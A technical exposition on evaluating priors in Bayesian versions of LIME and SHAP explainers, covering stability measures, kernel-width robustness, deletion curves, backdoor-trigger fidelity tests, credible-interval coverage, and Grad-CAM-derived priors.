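To measure robustness to kernel width, Zhao and colleagues draw two widths at random from a plausible range, explain the input with each, and divide the distance between the two lists of coefficients by the difference between the widths. They repeat this for 5,000 pairs and take the median ratio. Suppose that, as the width grows from 1.5 to 2.0, the coefficient for card use falls from 0.25 to 0.19, the coefficient for debt rises from 0.20 to 0.28, and the others do not change. The Euclidean distance between the two lists is 0.10, so the ratio is 0.2 per unit of width.

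Sampling noise can inflate this ratio. With n = 100, two runs at the same width typically differ by about 0.09 across those two coefficients. If the two widths are only 0.01 apart, noise alone produces a ratio of about 9. Zhao and colleagues limited the problem by using around 1,000 perturbations. The width affects only the weights in LIME, so reusing the same queries for every width removes most of the noise from the comparison without extra queries.

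A prior lowers the ratio because its mean does not depend on the width, and an explainer that returns only its prior scores a perfect zero. A narrower kernel gives the queries less weight, which increases the prior's share of the explanation. An explanation may therefore seem robust at small widths mainly because it is mostly prior, so it helps to report the prior's share at both ends of the range. The median can also hide a sign change that occurs in only a small part of the range. Some sensitivity to the width is correct. On the synthetic data of Zhang and colleagues, an explanation that stayed the same at every width would have been wrong at one of the two scales.

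The usual measure of stability is the local Lipschitz ratio, which Slack and colleagues take from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola:

L(x) = max ‖β(x) − β(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

The maximum is over all inputs x′ within a small distance ε of x, and lower values mean greater stability. A program can check only some of these neighbours, and the maximum tends to grow as it checks more. A fair comparison of two explainers therefore uses the same neighbours for both. Sampling noise can also inflate the ratio. For two applicants in the same bins, tabular LIME's explanations differ only by sampling error, but dividing that error by a tiny distance gives a huge ratio. Running the explainer twice on the unchanged input shows how much of the difference is noise.

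A faithful explanation may also produce a large ratio if the model has a real threshold nearby. According to Conti and colleagues, Agarwal and colleagues criticised the measure for assuming that a model behaves similarly on similar inputs. They proposed relative versions that compare the change in the explanation with the change in the model's output or internal representation. These are fairer to a faithful explainer, but a constant explainer still gets a perfect score.

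Lipschitz scores can also improve for reasons other than the prior. Slack and colleagues report that their Bayesian explanations were 53% more stable on average than those of LIME and SHAP, but only the Bayesian versions used adaptively chosen perturbations. With the same perturbations, their posterior mean equals LIME's estimate, so the gain probably came from the choice of perturbations rather than the prior.

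A stability score applies only to the model and explainer that produced it. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, fine-tuned three image networks on chest X-rays and measured how much the heat maps from before and after fine-tuning overlapped. InceptionV3 had the highest overlap with the attribution method LayerCAM (0.78, against 0.70 for DenseNet201), but DenseNet201 had the highest with Grad-CAM++ (0.69, against 0.64 for InceptionV3). ResNet50V2 came last with both methods, so only the top two swapped places, and the study covers a single task. Some of the difference between the heat maps may also accurately reflect how fine-tuning changed the network.

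In their results, the ranking of the models also changed with the measure. ResNet50V2 had the lowest overlap under both methods but the highest correlation between the heat maps, so a researcher using correlation as the main measure would have called it the most stable of the three. Elangovan and Ting also cite LATEC, a benchmark of 17 attribution methods and 20 metrics, in which disagreement between metrics made the rankings of the methods unreliable. Anyone testing a prior should choose the measures before seeing the results.

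### Removing features and planting a cause

Fidelity is harder to measure because nobody knows the correct explanation of a complex model. Deletion and insertion curves use the model's own behaviour as a substitute. Deletion removes features in order of claimed importance, starting with the highest, and records the predicted probability after each step. If the top-ranked features drive the prediction, the probability drops early and the area under the curve is small. Insertion starts from an empty input and adds features in the same order, so a large area is better.

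Suppose a classifier gives an image of four patches a probability of 0.90 of showing a dog. Removing the patches one at a time in the order given by one explanation lowers the probability to 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. Another explanation's order lowers it to 0.80, 0.70, 0.20 and 0.05. The areas under the two probability curves are 0.27 and 0.54, so the first explanation is better by this measure.

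These curves give no automatic advantage to an explainer that returns only its prior, which makes them more useful for testing priors than any measure of agreement. However, an image with half its patches greyed out resembles nothing in the training data, and the probability may fall because the image looks odd. Sarpong and Commey list such unnatural perturbations among the common failure modes of attribution methods. The curves also depend only on the order of the features, so a prior could double every coefficient without affecting them. If the model recognises a dog from either its face or its coat, deleting one of the two changes little, and an explanation that correctly ranks both at the top scores poorly on the deletion curve. Finally, the curves favour LIME over methods that define importance differently, because LIME is fitted to predict the effect of greying out patches.

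Slack and colleagues hid the parts of handwritten digits that an explanation ranked as most important and asked 31 participants to name the digit. They assumed that a better explanation would make this harder. The task shows which strokes people need to recognise a digit, but a neural network may rely on different ones.

A more direct test uses a cause that has been planted in the image. A backdoor is a small pattern, or trigger, that an attacker has trained a network to associate with a particular wrong answer. When the trigger appears in an image and the network gives that answer, the trigger is the known cause. Zhao and colleagues score the overlap between the trigger and the area an explainer highlights by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover together. They let each explainer highlight as many pixels as the trigger has, because highlighting more would lower the score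 even if it included the whole trigger.

Overlap scores drop sharply with small errors in position. If an explainer finds a four-by-four trigger but places it two pixels too far right and two too low, the score is 0.14. At four pixels off, it is zero, the same as for a guess in the opposite corner. Zhao and colleagues therefore also measured the average distance to the trigger. Their prior came from a backdoor detector. For both infected networks, the prior alone had the lowest overlap but the shortest distance, while the combined explanation had the highest overlap.

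Backdoors are also an easy case, because a single compact pattern determines the prediction, whereas ordinary predictions usually depend on many weaker features. A prior from a backdoor detector should also be tested on clean images, where highlighting a trigger would be a mistake.

Some fidelity scores test almost nothing. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* measures SHAP's fidelity by the gap between the model's output and the sum of the attributions plus the baseline. It reports nearly perfect scores, but SHAP is designed to make that gap zero. If the bank's average prediction were 0.40, assigning the whole 0.31 difference between the applicant's prediction and that average to years in the job would also score perfectly.

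Agreement with another attribution method is also weak evidence that a prior has helped. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues of six methods, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A prior taken from one of the methods being compared will also raise agreement by construction.

### Coverage of credible intervals

To test calibration, one repeats the explanation many times and counts how often the 95% credible interval contains a reference value, which should be close to 95% of the time. Slack and colleagues computed intervals from 100 perturbations and used a fit to 10,000 perturbations as the reference. Coverage ranged from 91.4% to 97.2% for their version of LIME, and from 87.9% to 98.4% for their version of KernelSHAP.

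Wide intervals can have high coverage and still be useless. For one class of handwritten digits, Slack and colleagues varied the prior on the noise variance. Coverage fell to 72% when a prior with the weight of 100 observations put the noise close to zero, and it reached 100% in nine of the 25 settings. They concluded that the calibration was not very sensitive to these choices, but a 95% interval with 100% coverage is also miscalibrated. Reports of coverage should include the average interval width. Narrow intervals mean little by themselves, because a larger λ shrinks them whatever the black box returns. D-efficiency, a measure based on the volume of the posterior's uncertainty that Chugh and colleagues use to compare ways of choosing perturbations, has the same limitation.

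Average coverage can also hide the cases in which a prior does harm. In the earlier one-feature example, the prior and the queries each contribute a precision of 50. Assuming the noise model is correct, the 95% interval contains the target in 99% of runs if the prior mean is exactly right, 91% if it is off by 0.2, and 48% if it is off by 0.4. Over many features whose true values follow the prior, coverage still averages 95%, so it is worth reporting separately for the features on which the prior was furthest from the reference.

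### What a large-sample fit can stand in for

Measuring coverage and bias requires a reference value, usually the explanation from ordinary LIME with a very large number of perturbations. This closely approximates what LIME would give with unlimited queries and the same settings. Comparing estimates with it shows how much error comes from having few perturbations and how far the prior has moved the explanation.

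The large-sample reference is a poor substitute for a true account of the model. If card use and income interact in the black box, the reference will have the same misleading single coefficient as a small-sample fit, only more precise. A prior that correctly indicated the interaction could then appear to add bias. The reference also depends on the kernel width and on how LIME draws perturbations, which defines what "local" means in Sarpong and Commey's analysis. LIME's coefficients measure something different from Shapley values or real-world causal effects, however many queries are used.

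The same confusion arises with SHAP. Hwang and colleagues found that condensing the background data into clusters made repeated runs agree much more closely. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, however, the resulting explanations were roughly three to eight times as far from the full-background explanations as those from random samples were. They point out that clustering changes the quantity that SHAP estimates, so the gap is not simply an error. But random sampling would still have been better for someone who wanted the full-background explanation, even though its results varied more between runs.

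A reference also has to be precise. Default image LIME can give different attributions on repeated runs even at a very large n, so at least two reference fits with different random seeds should agree before anyone uses them to judge a prior. The reference's own prior must be negligible, and its queries must not be used to build the prior under test.

### A comparison that isolates the prior

Once the tester has a reference, they can run the explainer many times on the same input and report bias and variance separately. The squared bias and the variance add up to the mean squared error. The table shows this breakdown for the card-use coefficient in the loan example, with a reference of 0.25 and n = 100. Each prior combined with queries has a share of one half.

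| Explainer | Average | Bias | Standard deviation between runs | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | 0.250 | 0 | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| Prior mean 0.22 | 0.235 | −0.015 | 0.023 | 0.028 |
| Prior mean 0.22, no queries | 0.220 | −0.030 | 0 | 0.030 |
| Prior mean 0 | 0.125 | −0.125 | 0.023 | 0.127 |
| Shuffled prior, mean 0.04 | 0.145 | −0.105 | 0.023 | 0.108 |

All three combinations of a prior with queries vary by the same amount between runs, so a consistency test could not distinguish them, even though their errors differ by a factor of more than four.

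The most revealing control is to use the prior alone, without querying the model. In this example, the informative prior cuts the error from 0.046 to 0.028, but returning the prior's value of 0.22 would have done almost as well, so the queries added very little. It is worth checking whether this holds for other applicants, since a fixed prior will do worst on the unusual cases where an explanation matters most.

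A zero-mean prior of the same strength shows how much shrinkage achieves without prior knowledge. If it improves a score as much as the informative prior does, the means contributed nothing to that improvement. A shuffled prior keeps the same means but assigns them to the wrong features. In the last row of the table, card use receives the mean that belonged to years in the job. Shuffling preserves the overall size and spread of the prior, so any advantage of the original over many shuffles must come from matching the means to the right features. For a prior based on similar cases, an equivalent control takes the means from randomly chosen cases.

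Zhao and colleagues compared their method with the prior alone when testing fidelity, but not when testing consistency or kernel robustness. Their zero-mean version estimated the prior's strength from the data, so the two priors were not equally strong. They also did not test a shuffled prior. Their consistency results therefore show that a prior makes explanations more stable, which the algebra already implies, but not whether the prior's content helped.

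The comparison must also count the queries used to build the prior. If the bank explained forty earlier refusals with 100 queries each, the prior took 4,000 queries. If the bank uses it for only one applicant, ordinary LIME should get 4,100 queries, and its standard error would then be 0.007, far lower than any in the table. If the bank uses the same prior for 1,000 applicants, it adds four queries per applicant, and ordinary LIME barely improves with four more queries. A prior from a network's internal feature maps may need hardly any queries, but it requires access that a pure black-box method does not have. The comparison must also count the time taken to compute that prior.

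Goodness of fit should be compared by querying the black box on new perturbations and measuring how well each surrogate predicts the outputs, with errors weighted by the same kernel. Least squares always fits its own perturbations at least as well as a posterior mean does, so a comparison on those perturbations could never favour the prior.

The choice of inputs also matters. Hwang and colleagues found large disagreements even for predictions that the model made with high confidence, so explanations of clear-cut cases are not necessarily stable. Five runs on an input give ten pairs to compare, but these are not ten independent observations because the pairs share runs. Testing can also take a long time. One of Hwang and colleagues' configurations, with 9,000 inputs, took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, and each repetition took as long again. For the same computing time, it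 will often be better to test fewer inputs with more runs each.

The last component is a model whose true feature importances are known. Conti and colleagues use synthetic datasets with known importances. Writing the rule into the function itself is safer than building it into training data, because a model trained on the data might learn a different rule. A simple test pairs a scoring function that ignores postcode with a prior that gives postcode a coefficient of 0.20. If the prior is worth 50 fully weighted queries on a standardised feature, the explainer needs 450 such queries before the false coefficient falls to 0.02. The reverse test pairs a function that relies on postcode with a strong prior that its coefficient is near zero, and shows how many queries an auditor would need to uncover the dependence.

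## What a weak prior does

LIME already uses a Bayesian prior in its default settings. The prior is centred on zero, contains no information about the model or the input, and usually has little influence. Two Bayesian versions of LIME make such a prior explicit. Their coefficients are nearly the same as LIME's and vary just as much between runs, but each coefficient comes with a credible interval.

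### The prior inside LIME

LIME's ridge regression computes

β = (X′WX + rI)⁻¹X′Wy

where r is the penalty. This is the formula for the posterior mean with μ0 = 0 and λ/α = r. According to Garreau and von Luxburg, tabular LIME uses r = 1, the default in scikit-learn. The implied prior therefore has λ = α, so the prior standard deviation of each coefficient equals the standard deviation of the gaps between the black box and the linear fit. In the loan example, that is 0.2, and the default penalty amounts to expecting every coefficient to lie between about −0.4 and 0.4.

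A prior this wide hardly matters when there are many perturbations. With 5,000 equally weighted perturbations, a quarter of which keep the applicant's card-use bin, the centred card-use column has a sum of squares of 5,000 × 0.25 × 0.75, or about 940. With a penalty of 1, the prior share is 0.1%. With 100 perturbations, the sum is about 19 and the prior share is 5%, which lowers the card-use coefficient from 0.25 to 0.24.

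Garreau and von Luxburg checked this by running tabular LIME 100 times on a linear black box with 5,000 perturbations and a wide kernel. A penalty of 1 gave the same results as no penalty, and the coefficients visibly shrank only at a penalty of 1,000. KernelSHAP has no penalty, so it has no built-in prior of this kind.

### Fitting the prior from the queries

Zhao and colleagues' program, BayLIME, has an option they call "non-informative". It keeps the prior mean at zero and estimates λ and α from the same queries used to estimate the coefficients. It searches for the values that maximise the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the observed outputs averaged over all the coefficients that the prior allows. This average falls if λ is too large, because the prior rules out coefficients that would explain the outputs, or too small, because the prior spreads its probability over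 very large coefficients that the outputs do not support.

There is no direct formula for the best pair, so BayLIME uses an established iterative algorithm. In its standard form, each round computes the posterior mean μn from the current λ and α, and then a number γ, which is the sum of 1 − k over the independent directions of the coefficients, k being the prior share in each. It counts how many coefficients the queries have effectively determined. The program then sets

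λ = γ / Σⱼ μnⱼ²
α = (n − γ) / Σᵢ wᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢμn)²

and repeats until the values settle.

When the features are uncorrelated and the queries determine each of them equally well, the fitted prior variance, 1/λ, equals the average squared least-squares coefficient minus the sampling variance of one coefficient. Suppose the loan applicant's four coefficients are 0.25, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.04 with n = 100. Their average square is 0.0285, and the sampling variance is 0.046², or 0.0021. The fitted prior variance is therefore 0.0264, so λ is about 38 and the prior share is 7.5%.

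The same formula shows how a fitted prior can become strong unintentionally. If no feature affects the black box's output, the estimated coefficients contain only sampling noise. With four features, the average of their squares then falls below the sampling variance in about 59% of runs. The best-fitting prior variance in those runs is zero, which shrinks all the coefficients and the widths of their intervals to zero. Zero is the correct value for the coefficients here, but 100 noisy queries do not justify intervals of zero width.

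In Zhao and colleagues' consistency test on house-price predictions, non-informative BayLIME and LIME had indistinguishable Kendall's W values at every sample size. The values were low below about 200 samples and rose as the sample size grew. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern with images.

Shrinkage that leaves the ranking unchanged may not affect W, but it would affect the kernel-width test. LIME and non-informative BayLIME also scored about the same on that test, at around 1,000 perturbations, which suggests that the fitted prior caused little shrinkage.

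### BayesLIME and BayesSHAP

Slack and colleagues fix the ratio of λ to α in advance and put a prior on the noise variance as well. In their notation, σ² is the noise variance (1/α), and the model behind their BayesLIME and BayesSHAP is

yᵢ ~ N(xᵢβ, σ²/wᵢ)
β ~ N(0, σ²I)
σ² ~ Inv-χ²(n₀, σ₀²)

The two methods differ only in their weights, which come from LIME's kernel in BayesLIME and from KernelSHAP's in BayesSHAP. The inverse chi-squared distribution in the last line is a standard prior for a variance. It is equivalent to already having n₀ observations with an average squared gap of σ₀². Slack and colleagues set both n₀ and σ₀² to 10⁻⁶, so this prior has practically no effect.

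The second line gives each coefficient a prior precision of λ = 1/σ² = α. The ratio λ/α is therefore exactly 1, the same as LIME's default penalty, and σ² cancels out of the posterior mean:

μn = (X′WX + I)⁻¹X′Wy

Given the same perturbations and weights, BayesLIME returns the same coefficients as LIME, so its coefficients vary as much as LIME's when it is rerun with new perturbations. Slack and colleagues claim that BayesSHAP likewise matches KernelSHAP, but this holds only for a version of KernelSHAP with a penalty of 1.

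Because the prior is tied to σ² and has a mean of zero, expecting a smaller error also means being more confident that no feature matters. If the loan model were almost perfectly linear near the applicant, with gaps of only 0.01, the prior would place a card-use coefficient of 0.25 twenty-five standard deviations from its expected value. The practical effect is small, since the prior share would still be only 5% with equal weights and n = 100. But this prior is hard to defend as a description of what someone believes before querying a model.

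### What the interval adds

Once the noise variance is averaged out, each coefficient has a Student's t distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than a Gaussian. Its variance is roughly s² times the matching diagonal entry of (X′WX + I)⁻¹, where s² is the weighted sum of squared gaps plus the sum of squared coefficients, all divided by n. The distribution and its variance both have exact formulas. BayesLIME took about 20 seconds to explain one photograph, compared with 139 seconds for an earlier Bayesian method by Guo and colleagues that estimates its parameters by repeated simulation.

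In the loan example with n = 100, the 95% interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.33 for card use and from 0.10 to 0.28 for debt. A bank that saw both intervals would know not to name a main reason yet. With n = 5,000, the intervals narrow to 0.24–0.26 and 0.19–0.21, and card use clearly ranks first.

Checking by eye whether two intervals overlap is a cautious way to compare coefficients. With n = 500 the intervals still overlap, yet the posterior probability that card use has the larger coefficient is about 96%. At n = 100 it is 77%, which is more useful to a loan officer than knowing that the intervals overlap. A program can compute this probability by drawing sets of coefficients from the joint posterior and counting how often card use has the larger one.

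Slack and colleagues also tested whether a single run can indicate how much repeated runs would vary. They explained a linear and a strongly curved toy function, each with 25 and with 250 perturbations, and ran LIME 1,000 times and BayesLIME once in each case. BayesLIME's interval was widest for the curved function with 25 perturbations, the hardest of the four cases.

### The coverage test

The main evidence for the intervals is a calibration test in which Slack and colleagues checked 95% intervals from 100 perturbations against a fit to 10,000. The table gives coverage, in per cent, by black box and dataset.

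| Black box and data | BayesLIME | BayesSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, COMPAS | 95.5 | 87.9 |
| Random forest, German Credit | 96.9 | 89.6 |
| VGG16 network, four classes of photographs | 91.4–94.8 | 89.2–94.6 |
| Small neural network, handwritten digits 1 to 7 | 95.2–97.2 | 90.1–98.4 |

The results for BayesLIME are good. Slack and colleagues call BayesSHAP well calibrated too, but that overstates its results. Coverage of its 95% intervals was below 92% in six of thirteen tests, and on COMPAS the intervals missed 12% of the time instead of 5%. (The text of their paper gives 89.2% as the lowest coverage, but the table beside it has 87.9%.) All of these models date from 2021 or earlier, and the photographs had only 20 superpixels each, so 100 perturbations always outnumbered the features.

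Their test of 25 noise priors, on images of the digit 4, shows how a strong prior on σ² can spoil calibration. Coverage stayed between 94% and 99% in fifteen settings and fell to 72% in one. The prior in that setting adds 100 imaginary observations with almost no error to 100 real ones, which halves the estimated noise variance and narrows the intervals by about 30%. Coverage was 100% in the other nine settings, where σ₀² was 1 or more. The network returns probabilities between 0 and 1, which can't have a variance above 0.25, so these priors set the noise higher than it could be.

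This experiment changed only the prior on the noise, which affects the width of the intervals but not the coefficients. The ratio λ/α stayed at 1 throughout, so the experiment did not test strong priors on the coefficients, although it can be misread that way.

Chugh and colleagues compared the average width of 90% intervals for BayesLIME, BayLIME and their own method, EAGLE, and showed examples from German Credit and Adult Income in which EAGLE's intervals were the narrowest. They interpret narrow intervals as a sign that important features can be separated from unimportant ones with confidence, which is justified only if the intervals also have the right coverage.

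### The study with 31 people

Slack and colleagues compared two ways of choosing an explanation in an experiment with masked digits. For each of 15 images, they computed explanations with between 3 and about 3,000 perturbations. They kept the LIME explanation with the best fidelity score and the BayesLIME explanation with the highest P(ε = 0), the posterior density of a zero gap between surrogate and black box. Students and researchers with a background in computer science then guessed the masked digits. They were wrong 25.7% of the time for LIME and 30.7% for BayesLIME, and the higher error rate favours BayesLIME.

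The reported statistics are inconsistent. If each rate had a standard error of 0.003, a difference of five percentage points would give a p-value far below the reported 0.028. If all 31 people guessed all 15 digits for both methods, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.03, which is roughly consistent with the p-value. The reported standard error is therefore probably a mistake, and the evidence for a difference is modest. That evidence also comes from only 15 images, so a few unusual digits could account for much of the difference.

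Even a convincing difference would be weak evidence about the prior, because BayesLIME and LIME have the same coefficients for the same perturbations. Only the rule for picking one explanation out of several differed. P(ε = 0) is approximately 0.4/s, so choosing the highest value mostly means choosing the explanation with the smallest weighted error on the perturbations used to fit it. The participants never saw a credible interval, so the study did not test whether intervals help people judge an explanation.

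### When a weak prior is strong

Whether a penalty of 1 is small depends on the size of X′WX, and the proximity weights can make that matrix tiny. For example, with 1,000 perturbations, an average weight of 0.001 and a binary feature present in half of them, X′WX is 1,000 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.5 in a one-feature fit without an intercept. The prior share is then 1/(1 + 0.5), so the coefficient shrinks by two thirds. With an unpenalised intercept, the centred column contributes only 0.25, and the coefficient shrinks by four fifths.

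BayesLIME's interval can be narrow and still exclude the true coefficient. Suppose the true coefficient is 0.25, the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.2, and every weight is 0.001. The fit without an intercept gives a coefficient of 0.083 with a 95% interval from 0.071 to 0.096. The interval is narrow because the tiny weights make the noise estimate s² far too small. A coverage test would detect the problem, since 10,000 perturbations would give a coefficient of 0.21, far outside the interval.

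Average weights this low are realistic for images. In the kernel that Tan and colleagues analyse, a perturbation with m superpixels switched off has weight exp(−m/ν²), where ν is the kernel width. The table shows the results for 1,000 perturbations of an image with 20 superpixels, each switched off half the time. The last column again uses the one-feature formula without an intercept.

| Kernel width | Average weight | Contribution of the queries | Prior share |
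|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.67 | 343 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 0.10 | 54 | 2% |
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.37 | 73% |
| 0.25 (default) | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 99.9% |

This agrees with Tan and colleagues' diagnosis that the penalty dominates LIME's fit when the kernel is narrow. In their experiments on photographs, with 2,048 perturbations and kernel widths of 0.25 and 0.5, the surrogate explained almost none of the variation in the network's output. LIME keeps the penalty constant while the sum over perturbations grows, so more queries eventually outweigh it, but at the default width it would take about a million perturbations for the sum to match the penalty.

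When Tan and colleagues removed the penalty, agreement between runs improved only slightly. Almost all the weight still rested on the few perturbations closest to the original image, and these cannot determine 20 coefficients. Giving every perturbation the same weight helped much more, but it also changes the neighbourhood that the explanation describes.

Their own solution builds the weights into the sampling. It keeps each superpixel with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/ν²)) and gives every perturbation a weight of 1. At a width of 1, a perturbation typically removes about five of the 20 superpixels, and 1,000 queries contribute 731 instead of 0.37. At a width of 0.25, a given superpixel is switched off only about once in nine million draws. Nearly every query would then be the unaltered photograph, and repeated explanations could agree perfectly without containing any information about individual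 superpixels. Sampling from the kernel therefore only works with a wider kernel than the default.

Non-informative BayLIME handles uniformly small weights better than BayesLIME does. If every weight is 0.001, its estimate of α becomes 1,000 times larger, which offsets the small weights and keeps the coefficient in the example at almost exactly 0.25. Dividing all the weights by their average before fitting does much the same for BayesLIME or ordinary LIME. Neither approach helps if a few perturbations have nearly all the weight, because both still count the others as observations.

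### What the intervals leave out

A credible interval describes uncertainty about the coefficients of one linear fit, for one kernel and one way of drawing perturbations. It does not account for the possibility that a straight line is the wrong shape. The curved surrogates in *Beyond Linear Surrogates* fitted better than LIME's straight lines, and their errors varied less from case to case. BayesLIME reports the size of the gaps between surrogate and black box separately, so a reader who looks only at the interval around a coefficient will miss it.

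Slack and colleagues tried to link interval width to accuracy using a function of x and y that follows a different linear rule in each quadrant. Narrower intervals went with coefficients closer to the true rule. This need not hold near a boundary between quadrants. Where y is positive, the coefficient of x is 0.3 when x is positive and −0.8 when x is negative. For an input with x just above zero, and perturbations spread evenly over both sides, the best linear fit gives x a coefficient of −0.25. More queries would narrow the interval around −0.25, which has the wrong sign for that input.

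A smaller neighbourhood would fix that case, but there is no widely accepted criterion for choosing the kernel width on real data, as *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) notes. In its simulations with known structure, narrower kernels recovered the structure more clearly. *Green LIME* also describes the choice of width as still under discussion. Agreement between runs is a poor guide to the right width. *OptiLIME* (2020) showed on a toy dataset that widening the kernel makes repeated explanations agree more but worsens the linear fit, so tuning the width for consistency alone would give the least local explanation. Sarpong and Commey treat locality as a modelling assumption about which perturbations can stand in for nearby alternatives to the input. An interval computed under one such assumption does not account for uncertainty about which assumption to use.

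The perturbations may also be unrealistic. Tabular LIME may query the bank's model about a person with a very low income, hardly any debt and an unused card with a huge limit. The model's output for such a person may have little to do with how it treats real applicants, yet it narrows the interval as much as any other query. Slack and colleagues acknowledge that BayesLIME and BayesSHAP are probably vulnerable to an attack they had published earlier, in which a discriminatory model detects perturbations and returns harmless answers for them. An auditor who queried that model 5,000 times would get narrow, well-calibrated intervals around coefficients that describe only the harmless answers.

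## Building an informative prior

A weak prior leaves LIME's coefficients as variable as they are without one. A stronger prior can steady them, and it adds little bias only if its mean is close to the coefficients that unlimited queries would give. In 2020, Zhao and colleagues tried three ways of finding such a mean: averaging explanations of similar inputs, running a different explanation method, and running a tool that tests the model for a planted fault. Later work has also used explanations of the whole model, and language models can now suggest coefficients for ordinary regressions.

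For a "full" informative prior in BayLIME, the user supplies μ0, λ and α. For a "partial" one, the program instead estimates α from the queries. Zhao and colleagues consider the partial option more practical and used it in their fidelity tests.

Fitting α makes the explanation rely more on the prior where a straight line fits the model badly. In the loan example with n = 100, the card-use column contributes 18.75α to the precision. A prior with λ = 40 supplies 8% of the total precision when the gaps between the model and the linear fit have a standard deviation of 0.2, and 25% when the standard deviation is 0.4. A prior that came from earlier straight-line fits may be no better where the line fits badly.

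### Explanations of similar inputs

The simplest prior averages each feature's coefficient over earlier explanations of similar inputs and sets λ to the number of those inputs. Zhao and colleagues used this prior to test consistency and robustness to the kernel width. It takes no extra work if the explanations already exist, but they admit they have no rigorous rule for deciding which inputs are similar.

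For tabular LIME, similar inputs should at least share a bin. The card-use coefficient compares heavy use with all other levels for someone who uses 92% of the card limit, but for someone who uses 5%, it compares light use with all other levels and is probably negative. Averaging the two would be meaningless, so the bank should average the card-use coefficient only over applicants in the same card-use bin.

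If earlier applicants match the present one in every bin, their explanations would converge to the same values with unlimited queries, so a prior built from them adds no bias. But the bank could get the same benefit by pooling the old queries with the new ones. LIME's default tabular code draws its perturbations without regard to the applicant, so the bank could store 5,000 queries once, recompute the columns of ones and zeros and the weights for each applicant, and need no prior. A prior from similar cases is more useful for images and text, where the perturbations are altered copies of one input, or when the bank has kept the explanations but not the queries.

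Averaging can also hide how an input differs from others. Suppose heavy card use has a coefficient of 0.40 for applicants with low incomes and 0.05 for the rest. If the earlier cases are split evenly between the two groups, the prior mean is 0.225, which is wrong for both. With 400 such cases, the counting rule sets λ = 400. The prior share is then 46% at n = 100, and a low-income applicant's estimated coefficient falls from 0.40 to 0.32. Under this rule, collecting more cases strengthens the prior even though the two groups still differ just as much.

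A better λ is the inverse of the coefficient's variance between cases, which can be estimated by subtracting the sampling variance of a single explanation from the variance across the earlier explanations. In the mixed group, the standard deviation between applicants is 0.175, so λ is about 33 and the prior share is 6.5%. The low-income applicant's coefficient then averages 0.39. In a more uniform group with a standard deviation of 0.065, λ would be about 240 and the prior share about a third.

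Neither rule detects an error shared by all the earlier explanations. Those explanations used the same perturbation scheme and the same kind of linear surrogate, so averaging them reduces sampling noise but leaves any shared bias. The prior mean also depends on the kernel more than Zhao and colleagues suggest. It stays fixed when the user changes the current kernel width, but it was computed from LIME fits at an earlier width and pulls the new explanation towards the result for that width.

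Resetting the random seed before every explanation can also cause trouble, because applicants in the same bins then get the same perturbations. Their explanations all contain the same noise, so averaging forty of them doesn't reduce it.

### Grad-CAM as a prior for images

An image classifier offers a source of prior knowledge that doesn't depend on perturbations. Grad-CAM uses the feature maps in the last convolutional layer of a neural network, which are coarse grids showing where the network has detected various patterns. It weights each map by how strongly it affects the predicted class, adds them up, and stretches the result over the image as a heatmap. Zhao and colleagues turn the heatmap into a prior mean as follows:

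1. Compute the Grad-CAM heatmap, which gives every pixel an importance.
2. Divide the image into superpixels with LIME's default algorithm and average the importance within each one.
3. Rescale the averages by their largest absolute value, so that they are on the same scale as the surrogate's coefficients.
4. Use the rescaled averages as μ0.

For example, if four superpixels have average importances of 0.8, 0.4, 0.1 and 0, and the largest coefficient is 0.20, the prior means are 0.20, 0.10, 0.025 and 0.

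If the rescaling uses the largest coefficient from the present queries, the prior mean is no longer independent of them, and with few queries the largest of many noisy coefficients is usually an overestimate. Taking the scale from earlier images would avoid this. Standard Grad-CAM also sets negative values to zero, so a superpixel that counts against the predicted class gets a prior mean of zero instead of a negative one.

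The averaging in step 2 favours small superpixels. One with 500 pixels and an average importance of 0.8 gets four times the prior mean of one with 4,000 pixels and an average of 0.2, although the larger one has twice the total importance. A LIME coefficient measures the effect of hiding the whole superpixel, so the total might be a better basis for the prior mean.

The prior precision comes from the dimensions of the network. For an input of i × j pixels and a last convolutional layer with d feature maps of size l × w,

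λ = d √(lw) / √(ij)

Each feature map again counts as one perturbed sample, and the ratio of the two sizes imitates LIME's proximity weights.

| Network | Input | Last convolutional layer | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 299 × 299 | 8 × 8, 2,048 maps | 54.8 |
| Xception | 299 × 299 | 10 × 10, 2,048 maps | 68.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 224 × 224 | 7 × 7, 2,048 maps | 64 |

The analogy is loose, and the formula does not depend on the heatmap's accuracy. It gives ResNet-50 a higher λ than Inception V3, although Zhao and colleagues found Grad-CAM noticeably worse on ResNet-50. They suspect that stretching a 7 × 7 grid to 224 × 224 pixels loses too much detail. The formula also has no obvious counterpart for vision transformers, which have no final convolutional layer.

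Measuring the error directly would be safer. One could explain a few dozen images with a very large number of queries, compare the coefficients with the rescaled heatmaps, and set λ to one over the mean squared difference. These queries are needed only once per network.

### Does the Grad-CAM prior improve fidelity?

Zhao and colleagues compared BayLIME with LIME, KernelSHAP and Grad-CAM on all three networks. For each sample size (50, 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500), they used 1,000 randomly chosen photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. They scored the explanations with deletion and insertion curves.

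BayLIME did better than LIME and KernelSHAP on both measures, and the scores converged as n grew. Grad-CAM alone scored higher only when n was extremely small, below the number of superpixels. Zhao and colleagues put BayLIME's most useful range at about 100 to 400 samples. KernelSHAP, with its default settings, was noticeably less faithful and slower than both LIME and BayLIME. The prior added almost nothing to BayLIME's running time because a Grad-CAM heatmap is quick to compute.

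These results are stronger evidence for informative priors than any gain in consistency, but the average scores appear only in charts, so the size of the improvement is unclear. At the smallest sample sizes, λ may have been too low, because a well-weighted combination should rarely do worse than the prior alone. But BayLIME also kept only five features at those sizes, which could equally explain the result.

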